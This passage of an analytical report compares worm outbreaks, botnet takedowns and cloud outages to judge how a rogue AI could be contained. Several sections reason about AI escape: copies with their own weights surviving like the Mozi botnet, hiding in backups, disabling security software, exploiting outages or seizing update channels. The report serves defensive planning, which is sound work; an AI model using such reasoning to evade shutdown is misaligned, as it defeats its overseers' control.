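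WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. NHS England, which ran the emergency response, identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had an urgent referral cancelled, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organization reported harm to a patient. By May 19, the health service had found 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, 1% of the total. This count excludes the scanners and other devices that hospitals unplugged to protect them.

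Officials took most of a day to organize the response. The first trusts reported problems late in the morning, and the news reached NHS England's emergency team at 1:06 p.m. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m., but officials didn't settle that it would lead the response until 6:45 p.m., when the kill-switch domain was already working. The health service had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it locally, so trusts called whoever they could think of, including the police. The precautionary shutdowns added to the confusion because trusts without e-mail couldn't receive central advice. Staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones, which apparently worked well.

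A central organization is a control point only if it can act on what it knows. Before the WannaCry attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts and none had passed, but it could not require them to fix anything. It also had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its alerts about the patch. The health service set one up on the day of the attack and asked trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch or repaired the damage.

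### NotPetya and the trusted update

NotPetya struck on June 27, 2017, six weeks after WannaCry. Its makers planted it in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes, so customers received the malware from a supplier they trusted. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) traced the first infections to the program's update service. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its makers had kept no record of the codes needed to unlock the files, according to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020). In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other operations, including attacks on Ukraine's power grid (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020).

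NotPetya reached many foreign companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The Danish shipping company Maersk ran M.E.Doc on a single server, and its technology chief, Adam Banks, later said that the malware infected 55,000 user machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. At that point, he said, it "basically ran out of things to infect", according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019).

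Maersk had installed the patch that stopped WannaCry, but NotPetya had other ways to spread. An administrator with rights over the whole network had logged in to the M.E.Doc server the day before, and the malware obtained that login. Banks guesses that NotPetya would have reached just 400 or 500 machines if administrators had held such rights only for short, approved periods. This is one executive's guess, but it fits the models of networks with hubs. The hub in this case was an account, which a map of cables and machines would not show.

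Nobody at Maersk could have made a useful decision in seven minutes. Banks ordered the whole network shut down, and Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports that this took six to eight hours. *#Infosec19 Interview* (2019), an earlier interview with Banks in the same magazine, gives the time to turn off every computer as more than two hours. By either figure, the shutdown came far too late to stop the spread inside the company.

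Microsoft's security chief, Bret Arsenault, got a call at 4:13 a.m. saying that NotPetya had infected a supplier's device in Ukraine. ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks* quotes him as saying that the company had seconds to decide. Microsoft disconnected all of Ukraine from its network, even though its financial year was about to close and any network change could disrupt the year-end work. Microsoft was able to act quickly because it could divide its network by country and someone had the authority to do so. Nobody knows how far the malware would have spread if Arsenault's team had waited.

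NotPetya stopped spreading mainly because of its design. MalwareTech explained that the worm searched only the local network and shut each machine down about an hour after infecting it, so new infections were unlikely after the first hour. Unlike WannaCry, it had no kill switch that anyone could trigger remotely. Channel Post MEA reported that Microsoft thought the attackers had limited its reach on purpose.

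The number of machines NotPetya infected is uncertain. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* gives Microsoft's figure of fewer than 20,000, more than 70% of them in Ukraine, but Maersk alone counted about three times as many. Microsoft probably missed machines that never sent it telemetry.

The financial losses are better documented. Crosignani and colleagues collected the costs reported by eight large listed companies, which total about $1.8 billion. The drugmaker Merck lost the most, about $670 million. By a conservative estimate, the companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, and the losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. The researchers found no significant effect on the customers of those customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Heritage Valley hospitals in Pennsylvania went about a week without the computer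 systems they used for surgery, radiology and other essential work, and almost a month without their administrative systems.

One of the eight companies, the advertising group WPP, lost only $15 million, or about 0.04% of its assets, while the other seven lost between 0.3% and 1.6% of theirs. Crosignani and colleagues note that the damage was limited because WPP's systems were not fully integrated. This is the most direct evidence from NotPetya that looser coupling inside a company limits the damage. However, WPP may also have lost less because an advertising group has no ships or factories that stop when computers fail.

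### How Maersk rebuilt its network

NotPetya ruined 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 servers at Maersk. The company still had backups of much of its data, but the index to them was on an infected server. Maersk had also lost the working copies of its Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records who may log in to what. Without a copy, engineers would have had to rebuild the company's accounts and permissions worldwide from scratch.

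One copy survived because a power cut had taken a server in West Africa offline before the attack. The journalist Andy Greenberg put this server in Ghana in the best-known account, a 2018 article discussed in The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*. Two Maersk executives put it in Lagos, Nigeria: Banks in Infosecurity Magazine, and Andy Powell, who later ran the company's information security, in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. Banks thinks the copy saved up to four weeks, whereas Powell says it was the only reason Maersk could recover. Banks led the recovery, and his more modest claim is probably safer.

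A company jet collected the hard drive, and Maersk had the copy within three days of the attack. Engineers rebuilt the directory between the fourth and ninth days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. In ten days, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications. Its business shrank by only about 20% in that time because staff handled what remained by hand. Full recovery took three months. Cost estimates range from about $300 million to $700 million. Banks gave the higher figure in 2025, and it excludes lost revenue.

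Other organizations and their networks made this speed possible. Banks had about 2,000 technology staff, and IBM and the consulting firm Deloitte supplied another 10,000 people. He first planned to send offices a clean version of Windows on USB sticks, but no shop had enough sticks. Maersk then sent the software over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to their local offices, where staff copied it onto sticks. Port authorities let Maersk move containers for four weeks without customs clearance and file the papers later. Banks believes they agreed because the company had been open about the attack. If NotPetya had also disabled those firms and ports, the surviving copy of the directory would have been much less useful.

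### Comparing the three outbreaks

| Worm | Coupling | Central point used | Reaction time | What stopped the spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet | Loose: local networks, USB sticks and partner organizations | Defenders revoked stolen signatures through Verisign | About 12 months to the first report, 13 to the main patch | Patches in part, then the worm's expiry date |
| WannaCry | Tight: any unpatched machine within reach over the internet | Defenders used the kill-switch domain | 5.5 to 9.5 hours | The attackers' own kill switch |
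| NotPetya | Tight within companies, looser between them | Attackers used M.E.Doc's updates and administrator accounts | Too slow to matter inside Maersk, where the spread took 7 minutes | The malware ran out of machines on local networks |

In the table, tighter coupling goes with faster spread, but three cases can't establish that one causes the other. Stuxnet's makers deliberately limited its spread, which is partly why it was slow. For example, it deleted itself from a USB stick after infecting three machines. NotPetya spread quickly partly because its makers could start with the customers of one software company. A fair test would compare similar worms on networks that differ only in how tightly they are coupled, but there are no such pairs on record.

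These three outbreaks are also famous because defenses failed. National auditors don't investigate when a firewall or an automatic update stops a worm on its first day. Banks told Computer Weekly that after NotPetya, Maersk installed software that disconnects a suspicious machine before anyone questions its owner. When a related program called Bad Rabbit later reached an employee's computer in Russia, it infected no other device in the company, though Banks admits that the attack was not identical to NotPetya. Anyone who judged containment only by the worst outbreaks would miss cases like this and overestimate how often it fails.

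These outbreaks also make containment look easier than it might be with a rogue AI, because the makers of all three worms had limited them in some way, through an expiry date, a check for a domain, or a search confined to the local network. Human attackers may set such limits to hit one country, escape notice or hide from researchers. A rogue AI would not necessarily have any of these reasons. Without such limits, defenders would depend on patches, filters and disconnection, which in these three outbreaks took effect only after much of the damage was done.

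### Whether isolation protects

The server that saved Maersk's directory was useful because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack and because its copy of the directory was nearly up to date. The power cut lasted 48 hours, so the server had been disconnected for at most two days when the attack came. A server kept behind an air gap for years would also have survived, but its directory would have been out of date. Banks now recommends keeping backups online and disconnecting them in a weekly rotation, though he says nobody has found a good way to do this in the cloud.

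Such a backup also helps only if someone detects the malware quickly. NotPetya began destroying data about an hour after it arrived, so a copy from two days earlier was clean. Stuxnet circulated for at least a year before anyone discovered it, and a backup from any week of that year might have contained it. If a rogue AI quietly took over accounts for months, the offline copies might include those accounts, and restoring from these copies could let it back in.

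It is harder to tell whether disconnecting helped the NHS. Trusts that disconnected mostly escaped serious infection, but 156 of the 236 trusts had neither lockouts nor reported disruption, and many of them presumably stayed online. The National Audit Office says that the patch or a properly managed firewall would have kept WannaCry out. A trust with either protection gained nothing by disconnecting and lost access to its e-mail and test results, but disconnecting may have saved an unpatched trust with an open firewall. The office doesn't report how many of the disconnected trusts were in each position, so the benefit remains unknown.

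Disconnecting may even have made things worse for some machines. WannaCry shut itself down only if it could reach the kill-switch domain. MalwareTech confirmed this when he blocked the connection and lost his test machine's files, but nobody deciding whether to disconnect that Friday morning could have known it. Going offline reduced a hospital's risk of catching the worm before he registered the domain, but once he had, a hospital that was already infected needed its internet connection to stop the worm from encrypting its files.

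Long-term isolation also creates problems. About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer issued regular patches. Some copies were built into scanners that only the manufacturer could update. Trusts could have protected those scanners by disconnecting them from the network, but staff would have had to carry the images to doctors elsewhere in the hospital. Microsoft released a Windows XP patch immediately after the WannaCry attack, but updating a disconnected scanner would have had to wait until someone brought the patch, probably on a removable drive, which is how Stuxnet crossed an air gap.

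## What botnet takedowns show about lasting removal

The web address that stopped WannaCry did not remove the worm from machines that were already infected. Similarly, when police and security companies take down a botnet, they can sometimes cut hundreds of thousands of hijacked machines off from their operator within days, but cleaning those machines can take years. Botnets are good evidence about this delay because defenders have attacked dozens of them and, in a few cases, kept counting the infected machines long afterward.

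### How a takedown works

An operator can use a botnet only while the infected machines receive instructions, so defenders try to cut those instructions off. Researchers analyze the malware to find where it gets instructions, which may be a few central servers, a list of domain names or other infected machines. Prosecutors or companies then ask a court for permission to seize the servers and domains, and foreign police do the same in their own countries. They try to act at the same time, because an operator who still controls one server can use it to send the machines new addresses.

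After the seizure, the infected machines keep requesting instructions, but their requests go to a sinkhole, which records their internet addresses and sends no commands. The malware is still installed, so the sinkhole has to stay in place. In late 2008, the security company FireEye kept the Srizbi spam botnet from its operators by registering the domains the infected machines would contact next. After about two weeks, FireEye could no longer afford the registrations, and the operators took the botnet back, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

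To remove the malware, defenders usually pass the recorded addresses to internet providers and national response teams, which warn the computers' owners. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run sinkholes, sends network owners free nightly reports for this purpose. Defenders can also send an uninstaller through the botnet's own command system. This is much faster because it doesn't depend on the computers' owners, but police need legal authority to change software on private computers.

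### Conficker and the slow clean-up

Conficker was a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. Each day, every infected machine calculated the same list of 250 new domain names and tried to contact them. The operator could give orders by registering any one of those names, so defenders had to block all of them.

Microsoft, security researchers and the registries that manage endings such as .com formed the Conficker Working Group in early 2009. Three companies managed .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, the only endings the first version used. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees. By the time the group announced itself on February 12, it had registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

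The operator adapted within weeks. In late February, researchers identified a new version that could update itself directly from other infected machines. From April 1, it also calculated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The operator still had to get this version onto machines that the group had cut off, and a single unblocked name out of 250 was enough to do so. On March 10 and 17, the group mistakenly failed to register domains on its list, and the operator used them to update more machines. In all, nearly a million machines received the new version.

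Even so, the operator never regained most of the botnet. The group's members told The Rendon Group that this was their biggest success and that their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. A year after the outbreak began, between 5 and 13 million computers were still infected with one of the two early versions.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured the clean-up of the Conficker worm in 62 countries, using sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. Conficker suited the study because its operator had abandoned it, so any decline in infections reflected clean-up and not a change in the attackers' plans. In the typical country, infections did not peak until around the end of 2010, almost two years after defenders began blocking the domains the worm used to receive orders. The worm could still copy itself without orders, so it kept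 spreading until it ran out of vulnerable machines.

After the peak, infections fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate they halve about every eighteen months and take almost ten years to fall by 99%. Six years after the cut-off, nearly a million machines still had the worm.

Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programs to help owners clean their machines, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it seemed harmless by then. Two North American providers that warned their customers said that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so the owners of infected machines were apparently slower than average to upgrade.

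### Botnets without a central server

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had no central server to seize. Infected machines passed orders and stolen data to one another, and if a machine lost contact with the rest, it fell back on a list of 1,000 domains a week. The botnet appeared around September 2011. By 2014 it included an estimated 500,000 to 1 million machines, about a quarter of them in the United States, and had caused more than $100 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

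The takedown of GameOver Zeus began on May 30, 2014, with help from authorities in more than ten other countries. Under US court orders, the FBI and its partners redirected the infected machines' requests to substitute servers. *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported in July that all or nearly all active infected machines were communicating only with the substitute server, but the number of infected machines had fallen by just 31%. The clean-up was still far quicker than Conficker's, perhaps because GameOver Zeus was stealing from people's bank accounts and the warnings were recent.

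Asghari and colleagues were less impressed and described the operation as a tug of war. Somebody had started again with a new version of the malware. CIO Australia reported that researchers at Arbor Networks counted 127 victims on July 14 and 8,494 on July 25, after a large spam campaign. The new botnet was then only about 1% of the size of the old one, so the takedown had set its operators back a long way, but they could still build another. Evgeniy Bogachev, whom US prosecutors had charged as an administrator of GameOver Zeus, was still free a year later despite a $3 million reward, according to Fox-IT's *The Background of GameOver ZeuS* (2015).

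Sality lasted much longer. It began as a virus in 2003 and later became a botnet whose machines also passed orders directly to one another. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Sality gave its operator access to as many as a million machines at its peak. Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania and the security company CrowdStrike jointly disrupted it on August 31, 2026.

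In *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, Martin (2026) reports that each infected machine kept a list of well-connected machines that relayed messages. CrowdStrike put false entries into these lists until the machines lost contact with one another and with the operator. This cut off more than 15,000 machines, but Shadowserver and internet providers then had to find and warn the owners, and the operator is still at large.

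Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes Sality's long life to its decentralized structure. Sality may also have lasted because taking it down was a low priority. CrowdStrike estimates that the operator stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency over roughly eight years through the botnet's main malware, far less than the losses from GameOver Zeus.

### TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot

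TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot all depended on central servers, and criminals used all three to let ransomware into company networks. In October 2020, Microsoft obtained a US court order against TrickBot, which by the company's count had infected more than a million machines since 2016. Within about a week, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified. Of those 128, 59 were replacements the operators had just added. The operators were able to continue with the remaining servers, and they ran TrickBot until they shut it down themselves in early 2022.

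Police in eight countries took over Emotet's servers in January 2021. US authorities estimated that Emotet had infected 1.6 million computers in roughly the previous nine months. Investigators used the captured servers to send out an uninstaller, which removed Emotet on April 25 from the machines it reached. Emotet was almost completely gone, but in November 2021 TrickBot, another botnet that defenders had tried and failed to eliminate, began installing a new version of Emotet on machines it controlled.

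In August 2023, the FBI and authorities in six other countries acted against the Qakbot botnet. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected machines. It redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which told infected machines to download an uninstaller. The uninstaller did not remove any other malware that had entered through Qakbot, and nobody was arrested. By December, criminals were e-mailing a new version of Qakbot, though in small numbers.

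Botnets also came back after earlier takedowns. Sophos notes that police seized some of the Ramnit botnet's infrastructure in 2015 but it reappeared that fall, and that Dridex came back immediately after a takeover the same fall.

### Operation Endgame

Police forces now plan for these returns. In a joint campaign called Operation Endgame, they have struck every few months since May 2024 at the malware that criminals use to get into networks. In May 2025, they took down some 300 servers and 650 domains. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* says that the targets included successor groups that had emerged after the first strike. Police also targeted Qakbot and TrickBot again.

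Another strike, in November 2025, took down 1,025 servers. By then DanaBot, an earlier target, had resurfaced, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. In June 2026, police disabled 326 servers and 142 domains used by the malware SocGholish, Amadey and StealC. They also cleaned 14,971 websites that had been giving visitors SocGholish disguised as a browser update.

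In the newest strike, in November 2026, police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Of those servers, 102 belonged to StealC, which the same campaign had hit in June. The June strike had not eliminated StealC. Its operators may have rebuilt it, or the police may have found servers they had missed the first time.

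These figures count seized equipment, so it's hard to judge from them how well the campaign works. A better measure would be how many computers are still infected six months after each strike, or how much the operators have to spend to start again. The campaign may well be worthwhile even if every target returns, since criminals who are rebuilding have less time for attacks. But it would only be suppressing them for as long as the police keep up the strikes.

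### Home devices and the survival of Mozi

Many newer botnets consist of televisions, routers and cameras, whose owners may never notice an infection. In July 2026, Google and the FBI acted against NetNut, a network that relayed criminals' traffic through other people's devices (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). It had hijacked at least two million devices, including smart TVs and streaming boxes (The Yeshiva World, *GOOGLE, FBI Shut Down Massive Cyber Network*).

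Mozi is the clearest example of how hard such devices are to clean. It is a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar equipment that appeared in 2019. Its devices communicate directly with one another, and each stores a copy of the malware that it can pass on. In 2023, an unknown party sent out a kill switch that replaced Mozi with a program that did nothing on the network, and many people considered the botnet dead. Researchers suspect that either Mozi's makers or the Chinese authorities sent the kill switch.

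*MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) monitored Mozi for ten months in 2025 and found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day. Earlier studies, using somewhat different methods, counted 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. *MoZombie* found no new versions of the malware and no new commands, so Mozi was apparently running with nobody in charge.

Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, yet the total hardly changed, because Mozi kept infecting other devices that had the same old flaws. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that somebody connected a batch of old equipment. The kill switch removed the program from many devices but did not repair the flaws that had let it in.

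The researchers also found 83 devices that stayed active throughout the measurements. They made up 0.02% of the network, but 71% of the other devices had them in their contact lists at some point. Removing these hubs would probably disrupt communication within Mozi, but it might not stop the spread, because every infected device can search for victims and infect them by itself.

### How far the pattern holds

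The cases suggest that defenders can easily cut off a centrally commanded botnet, that cutting off a dispersed one is slow, and that eradicating either kind takes much longer.

| Botnet | Source of orders | Cut-off | Machines | Countries taking part | About a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conficker | Domain names that changed daily | From February 2009 | 5 to 13 million | More than 100, through their registries | Operator cut off, millions of machines still infected |
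| GameOver Zeus | Other infected machines, then domain names | May 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million | More than 10 | Accused administrator free, a successor already seen |
| TrickBot | Central servers | October 2020, incomplete | Over 1 million since 2016 | US court order, providers abroad | Still active |
| Emotet | Central servers | January 2021 | 1.6 million | 8 | Back after ten months |
| Qakbot | Central servers | August 2023 | Over 700,000 | 7 | Back within four months, on a small scale |
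| Sality | Other infected machines | August 2026 | Over 15,000 | 4 | Too early to know |

TrickBot was centrally commanded but still hard to cut off, because its operators replaced servers almost as fast as Microsoft disabled them. GameOver Zeus had no central command, yet defenders redirected nearly all of its machines within weeks. Decentralizing a botnet seems to lengthen the preparation for a takedown more than the takedown itself. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) reports that the work on GameOver Zeus took months and that the company's researchers called Sality the most complex takedown they had ever carried out.

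There is stronger evidence that cutting a botnet off from its operators does not eradicate it. The figures for Conficker and GameOver Zeus show this clearly, and Mozi survived even an attempt at removal. Emotet and Qakbot are partial exceptions because the servers that had sent orders to their infected machines could also deliver an uninstaller. Central command therefore helped defenders both cut off the machines and remove the malware. Both botnets still came back because their operators could infect new victims.

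A sinkhole works because infected machines wait for orders from somebody else, but a rogue AI might not. If it ran on stolen cloud accounts or depended on one company's model, defenders could cut off its access in much the same way. Copies that each had their own weights and hardware would need no orders, and would be more like Mozi. A leftover copy could also be far more dangerous than a leftover Conficker infection, because it might be able to rebuild the network itself, whereas Emotet needed its operators to do that.

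Conficker's clean-up was slow largely because the infected machines belonged to ordinary people. In 2010, about four-fifths of infections in most of the countries studied were on the networks of consumer internet providers. The specialized servers that a large model needs mostly belong to companies with technical staff and an inventory of their equipment. Those companies could probably clear their machines much faster than millions of households, provided they knew which ones to clear.

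### Acting across borders

The Conficker group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to block the new version's domains. ICANN had never tried to coordinate all the national registries in an emergency and had to use whatever contacts it could find. Some registries wanted to check their domestic rules or said they needed a court order. A few said that complying would break their law, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority eventually cooperated. China's registry, which the group had expected to be difficult, agreed quickly once a public holiday ended.

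Police operations take longer. The infrastructure of GameOver Zeus was in about half a dozen countries, and the U.S. Department of Justice said the success of the takedown had depended heavily on police abroad. Operation Endgame began in 2022, according to the RCMP (2025), Canada's federal police, so about two years passed before the first strike. Some suspects remain out of reach no matter how long investigators prepare. CrowdStrike believes the group behind Sality works from Bashkortostan in Russia, and Bogachev's last known home was also in Russia.

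Governments could act in less than two years, though. Police often delay a strike to collect evidence and identify suspects, which they might not do if a rogue AI were spreading. The Conficker effort is a better guide to an emergency. It moved quickly partly because volunteers and companies did most of the work without waiting for governments, though they occasionally shut down a legitimate website by mistake and had to restore it. Three weeks would also be far too slow against anything that spreads like Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Registries, cloud companies and courts would need to agree before such an outbreak on who may cut off what.

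### Botnets that nobody sees

Defenders can take down only the botnets they have found. Conficker was easy to notice. At 6 p.m. on November 20, 2008, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing the sensors of the research institute SRI, and by 9 the next morning it was 115,000 an hour. A quieter botnet might run for years without appearing in any study. CastleRAT, a target of the November 2026 strike, had features that made it hard to detect. By the time investigators traced 120 servers to it, it had been in use since at least the previous year.

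Even for known botnets, counts of infected machines are rough. A sinkhole misses machines behind firewalls that block their requests, and it may count one machine several times if its internet address changes. Asghari and colleagues cite research in which address counts were off by a factor of ten within days, and they corrected for this when comparing countries.

As with the famous worms, the choice of cases could also make defenders look less effective than they are. Police save their largest operations for botnets that have already survived ordinary defenses, and researchers rarely publish separate studies of small botnets that antivirus software wipes out in a month. The clean-up rates for Conficker are less affected because they track one known population of machines for years, although they too leave out any infected machines the sinkhole didn't record.

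## Cloud concentration as a weakness and as a control point

Conficker and Mozi lasted for years on machines that nobody maintained. Large AI models, by contrast, mostly run on specialized servers in the data centers of a few companies, which can switch the servers off remotely. If a rogue AI needs such servers, those companies could keep it from running. But they also do much of the ordinary economy's computing, so their mistakes affect many customers at once, and a deliberate shutdown would too.

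### Who owns the cloud and the AI chips

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services took 26% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, and no other company took more than 4%. The leaders' combined share of 61% is the same as in 2023, after a slight rise to 63% in 2025 (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). By market share, the cloud is no more centralized than it was in 2023, but the market has since grown from $68 billion a quarter to $168 billion, so customers probably depend on the same three companies for much more of their work.

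Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated, and has become more so. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. These estimates rely on company disclosures, analysts and press reports, and leave out chips smuggled into China.

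Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. If either developer lost control of a model on rented servers, the servers' owner could still turn them off. However, Epoch AI notes that a large part of the world's AI computing power is not used by the leading developers, so an escaped copy might find suitable servers elsewhere.

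### Four large outages

Accidents have had effects similar to switching off a large cloud provider, and they show how quickly a change can spread from a central point and how long repairs take.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose software watches computers for attacks, sent its customers an update with an error that its own checks had missed. The update was supposed to help the software spot new attacks, but it crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of machines affected by then at 8.5 million. That is about 109,000 a minute on average, more than fifty times the peak rate of Code-Red. The machines made up less than 1% of all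 Windows computers, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

The AWS outage of October 2025 began in Northern Virginia, where many other AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Automated programs keep the database's internet address up to date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one of these programs fell behind and wrote an old version of the address record over a new one. Another program then deleted the old version because it was out of date, which left the database with no address.

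Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites and filters out attacks, had an outage in November 2025. Its machines use a frequently updated file to recognize automated visitors. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes how a database change doubled the file's size. Cloudflare sent the larger file to its whole network, and the software that read it failed.

Microsoft had a global outage in November 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists police departments, schools, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected. *الأعطال التقنية تكشف هشاشة اعتماد العالم على شركات الحوسبة السحابية* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية, attributes the outage to a faulty update that overloaded servers.

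| Outage | Reach | Time to central fix | Time to full recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows machines | 78 minutes | Up to 11 days for about 99% of machines |
| AWS, October 2025 | One region, more than 17 million user reports | 2.6 hours | 14.5 hours, with the last databases back after 28 |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Most of its core traffic, 3.3 million user reports | About 3 hours | Just under 6 hours |
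| Microsoft, November 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of users, possibly more | Under 18 hours | About 18 hours |

The user-report figures come from the internet-measurement company Ookla, as cited in TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025). They show how many people complained, so they can't be compared directly with a count of crashed machines.

### Why some repairs took days

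Cloudflare's engineers repaired the network by putting an older, working copy of the file into the same queue that had distributed the bad one, then restarting the software. They had spent most of the previous three hours finding the cause. The system was alternately producing good and bad versions of the file, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. Once the engineers had tested the old file, they restored most services in about six minutes.

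CrowdStrike also corrected its update centrally, but the computers that failed to start couldn't download the correction. Administrators had to repair many of them by hand, so the recovery took days. SecurityWeek (2024) reports that Microsoft released a tool on the Saturday after the outage that let administrators make the repair from a USB stick. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of the affected software was back online by July 29.

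AWS restored the missing address after 2.6 hours, but recovery took another twelve hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it tried to reconnect to all of them at once when the database came back. There were so many that attempts expired before they finished and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Further backlogs then delayed the network settings of new servers, and automatic health checks took working equipment out of service. Danziger and Barabási described a similar problem in power grids, where damage to one network slowed the repair of another.

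Containing a rogue AI therefore depends partly on whether the central provider can still control the affected machines. Security software such as CrowdStrike's runs inside the computer it protects, so an AI with full control of that computer might be able to disable the software. A cloud company is in a stronger position because it manages its servers from outside the customer's software.

Even a cloud company can lose that control for a while. During the AWS outage, customers' servers that were already running kept running. But where the management system had lost contact with a physical machine, it could not shut down or otherwise change the state of the servers on it until it reconnected. AWS had reconnected to all its machines in the region by 5:28 a.m., more than five and a half hours after the outage began. A rogue AI on a disconnected machine might have kept running while the normal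 way of stopping it was unavailable, though AWS staff would presumably have had cruder options, such as cutting the power.

Customers had less control too. Many, including some using other regions, could not sign in to AWS's management website for about an hour and a half. They couldn't open a support request for almost three hours. Most Cloudflare customers who tried to log in to their dashboard during its outage also failed. A company that plans to stop a misbehaving AI agent through its provider's website needs a backup method, preferably with a different login.

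### Speed against caution

Central updates are fast because defenders want them to be. CrowdStrike tests its main software on its own computers, then with early adopters, before releasing it to everyone. The data update that caused the outage skipped these stages because it was meant to respond quickly to new threats. CrowdStrike said afterward that it would release such updates gradually, starting with a small group of machines.

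Updating machines in stages limits the damage from a bad update but delays a good one. Suppose a company updates 1% of its machines, waits an hour, updates 10%, waits another hour and then updates the rest. The waiting alone would use up the two hours that defenders had to filter Code-Red in the simulations by Moore and colleagues. Companies could agree on a few emergency measures that skip the waiting, but they would have to test them in advance, because a hurried defense can itself cause an outage. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare caused an outage of about 25 minutes while making changes to protect customers against a newly found flaw in widely used web software (Cloudflare, 2025).

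Attackers can also use a fast update channel, as NotPetya's makers did when they spread the malware through an accounting program's updates. A staged rollout would not slow a rogue AI that gained control of such a channel, because the AI could skip the stages. The people and accounts that can publish an update therefore need stronger protection than the machines that receive it.

The outages also suggest what a deliberate shutdown might cost. Haranas cites an estimate by the software company New Relic that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. New Relic sells tools for detecting outages, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would make officials hesitate to switch off a region with thousands of customers.

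Spreading services across several providers would reduce the disruption from shutting one down. After the Cloudflare outage, an expert quoted in Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) advised companies to use more than one provider for their internet addresses and to divide up their applications so that one provider's failure doesn't take everything down. If a hospital can move to a second provider, authorities can more easily switch off the first. The hospital's ability to move does not obviously help a rogue AI, which can look for servers at several providers whether or not the hospital uses them.

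Separate providers may still affect each other. In August 2025, heavy traffic to customers in AWS's Northern Virginia region badly congested the links between AWS and Cloudflare. A customer that used both companies for redundancy could have had trouble with both at once.

### What a model needs to run

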